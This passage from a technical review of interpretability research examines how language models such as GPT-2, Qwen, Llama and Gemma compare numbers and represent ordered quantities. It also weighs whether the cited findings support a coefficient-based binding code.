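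With 95.2% of the directions switched off on the year task, the pruned model's output probabilities stayed fairly close to the original's (a divergence of 0.23), but its exact-match score was only 0.33, compared with 0.77 on indirect object identification. Part of this difference may come from the task, since many later years are acceptable and a small change in probabilities can alter which one ranks first.

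In head 9.1 (layer 9, head 1), two of the retained terms scored highest on the start year's final digits, one in 100% of prompts and the other in 99.8%. One term in head 6.9 did so in every prompt. Ahmad and colleagues describe head 6.9 as performing "numerical discrimination", but each prompt contains only one complete year, so the head can find that year without comparing sizes. A score that rose steadily from 02 to 98 would be evidence that the head selects by size, but the averages they report can't show whether this happens.

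The method treats each matrix separately, so it can miss computations that depend on several components. The learned weights also do not show what each direction causes. The study covered only GPT-2 small.

### Subtraction: compare first, then select

A toy model of two-digit subtraction has one layer with four heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Its input, "$a - b =$", puts both numbers in the context. The model outputs a plus or minus sign and then the size of the difference.

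To choose the sign, the model uses attention patterns that depend on position. One head attends to $a$ and another to $b$, while the other two each favour one of the numbers and also attend to the symbols. Together they give many neurons an input of the form

$$n = c_1(a-b) + c_2$$

The activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so the model can treat plus as the default and raise the logit for minus in proportion to $b - a$ when $b$ is larger. Switching off the 270 neurons with a clear slope cut accuracy on the sign from 98.5% to 12.7%. Replacing every neuron's input with a straight-line fit left accuracy at 97.9%.

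Attention had therefore already subtracted one number from the other, using the fixed-pattern method described earlier for attention-only models. The MLP turned the graded difference into a decision. A linear readout could have done the same, because the decision depends only on the sign of $a - b$.

At the next position, where the model must output the size of the difference, attention does select by size, with one head attending to the larger number and another to the smaller. Making each of these heads attend only to its own number, and switching off the attention of the other two heads, slightly improved the model's predictions. The MLP then computes the difference from the two numbers. Its input is nearly the same for 33 − 10 as for 10 − 33.

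The QK circuit may not compare sizes to make this selection. The sign is now part of the input, so a head can find the larger number by attending to the first position when the sign is plus and the second when it is minus. As long as the sign is correct, this rule picks the same number as a direct comparison would. Forcing the wrong sign would distinguish the two mechanisms, because a head that compared sizes would still attend to the larger number.

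### "Is 1923 > 1987?" in six models

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, looked for the same comparison circuit in six pretrained models. The prompts had the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and every model was right at least 98% of the time. For each prompt with the answer "Yes", the researchers made a "No" version by swapping the two numbers. They then copied one head's output at the last token from the "Yes" run into the "No" run, and measured how much of the difference between the two runs this removed.

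They also used principal component analysis to check whether "Yes" and "No" prompts were already separate in the residual stream before the strongest head's layer.

| Model | Strongest head | Share restored | Next head | Answers separate before that layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Layer 17, head 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Layer 24, head 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 22, head 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | No |
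| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 18, head 15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | No |
| Llama 3 8B | Layer 15, head 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | Yes, from layer 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 25, head 8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Partly, from layer 18 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, a head in layer 20 feeds the two strongest heads in layer 24. One of these contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other to a neuron that promotes "No". Adding a multiple of a head's main output direction shifted the model's preference between the two answers roughly in proportion to the multiple, and often reversed the answer.

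Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a localised circuit, whereas Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many components. The head scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose strongest head stands out from its second-strongest more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The main evidence that Llama differs from the Qwen models is how early the two answers separate.

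The researchers also infer that the Qwen heads create the "greater than" signal, because the answers are not separate in the heads' input but are separate in their output. But if the model had compared the numbers at an earlier token, a head that only carried the result to the last token would produce the same pattern. The first two principal components can also miss a signal that accounts for little of the variance.

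Comparing the first digits is enough to answer most of these prompts, because two random four-digit numbers have different first digits about 89% of the time. Patching the first digit of each number also changed the models' outputs the most. A test restricted to pairs with the same first digit, such as 1923 and 1987, would show whether the same heads matter for those pairs.

### Where one Qwen model compares two numbers

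A later study, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026), found a comparison at an earlier token. The study gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts ending with text like "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", using various pairs of two-digit numbers. Patching activations from this prompt into a run on 3 and 10 made the model answer 3, not 60. The patched activations therefore carried the position of the larger number, not its value.

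The mechanism begins at the second number. Head 14 in layer 14 attends to the first number whatever its value, and copies information about its size. The residual stream at the second number then contains

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert each number into a distance along its direction. To confirm that the model uses these directions, the team patched activations along them and changed the answers. Patching along both separately worked almost as well as patching the whole plane that contains them.

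A straight line across this plane separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. As in the subtraction model, a linear readout could therefore give the answer as "first" or "second", but this model uses its MLPs instead. Some neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers only within a limited range, and neurons in layer 15 combine these results into a signal that covers all the ranges. Freezing 12 comparison neurons, six in each layer, made patching in the plane much less effective.

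This could plausibly explain the Qwen2.5-7B result in the previous study. The strongest head was in layer 18, after the layers where the MLPs compare the numbers, so it may be retrieving the result of that comparison. Hindupur and colleagues describe a head with this role in their three-number task, where it combines the results stored at the second and third numbers. The two studies used different prompts, though, and one used the instruction-tuned version of the model. To test the explanation, one could freeze the comparison neurons at the second number and check whether the layer-18 head still writes the "Yes" or "No" signal.

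Probing also suggests that models store the result of a comparison separately from the two sizes. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained probes to estimate each number's size and found the estimates too noisy to order numbers within a factor of two of each other. Probes trained directly on which number was larger generally did better, and much better for four of seven open models.

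### Ordered directions in Gemma and Qwen

The Qwen mechanism uses a single direction for each number, even though its number vectors lie on a curve when plotted on their principal components. Among other ordered quantities, only some have simple geometry.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, had found that a Claude model represents the number of characters in a line along a curve. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar structure in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value of a quantity and counted how many principal components they needed to explain 90% of the variance between these averages:

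| Quantity | Components needed |
|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 |
| Column in a table | 1 |
| Indentation of Python code | 2 to 3 |
| Row in a table | 1 to 4 |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 4 to 5 |

Orders of magnitude did not appear in sequence in these plots. In the Gemma models, none of the 20 SAE latents that varied most with order of magnitude rose or fell steadily with it. Tokenisation could contribute if some activations were taken at the first digits of numbers. When a model processes one digit at a time, its activations at the 4 in "4729" cannot reflect whether the number will have one digit or four.

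The bracket result needs careful interpretation because a single component can explain most of the variance without putting the values in order. If one average lies far from ten others that are close together, the first component mainly separates the outlier from the rest. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 points in a distinct direction. Similarly, the first component in Singh's analysis of a Qwen model mainly separated 0 from the other digits.

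Bassi and Tomar then tested whether these directions carry the information that probes use. They replaced each token's coordinates along the top three directions with those of a token that had a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this lowered a probe's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.43, while doing the same along three random directions had almost no effect.

The paper reports that the chosen directions mattered more than 28 times as much as random ones for every model and quantity. Its results contradict this for order of magnitude in Qwen3-4B, where the probe's $R^2$, a measure of fit, fell by 22.2 with the chosen directions and 3.1 with random ones, a ratio of about 7. Some difference was likely in every case because the researchers chose directions along which the averages for different values were far apart.

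Bassi and Tomar state that this patching tests where the information is, not whether the model's output depends on it. This distinction matters because removing an ordered arrangement of years in GPT-2 had little effect on the predictions. Hindupur and colleagues provide stronger evidence because their patches changed the model's answers.

### Why these results do not show a coefficient code

Size-based selection and ordered directions both occur in models with MLPs, but neither implies that a model marks one of two entities by giving its vector a larger coefficient. An ordered direction represents the size or rank of one entity. Selection by size might create unequal coefficients, but in the subtraction model, the larger and smaller numbers pass through different heads with different OV matrices. This is closer to matrix binding, with "larger" and "smaller" as the two roles.

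In the formula for the Qwen model, $v_1$ and $v_2$ stand for the first and second positions, not for particular numbers. This differs from a coefficient code, although the formula looks more like one because it is a weighted sum of two vectors. If the prompt changes from "60 and 10" to "50 and 10", only the coefficient of $v_1$ changes, whereas a coefficient code would replace the vector for 60 with the vector for 50 and keep the same weight, say 0.7. The near-perpendicular directions are also evidence against a coefficient code here, since such a code would write both numbers through the same matrix.

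The "Yes" and "No" signals that Bhardia and colleagues found do not fit a simple coefficient code either. As argued earlier for a single head that attends only by position, fixed weights such as 0.7 for the first number and 0.3 for the second cannot separate true statements from false ones. A head that always gave 0.7 to the larger number also could not produce the signals, because swapping the numbers would leave its output unchanged.

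GPT-2's year task cannot settle the question because its context contains only one number to weight. The retrieval experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues involve several entities in pretrained models, but they test for position, identity and pointers, not the relative size of coefficients.

A direct test would use two entities with no natural size, such as two names, at a point where a pretrained model must store both in one vector. The matrix-fitting and coefficient-swapping tests described earlier could then show whether the names' coefficients encode their order.
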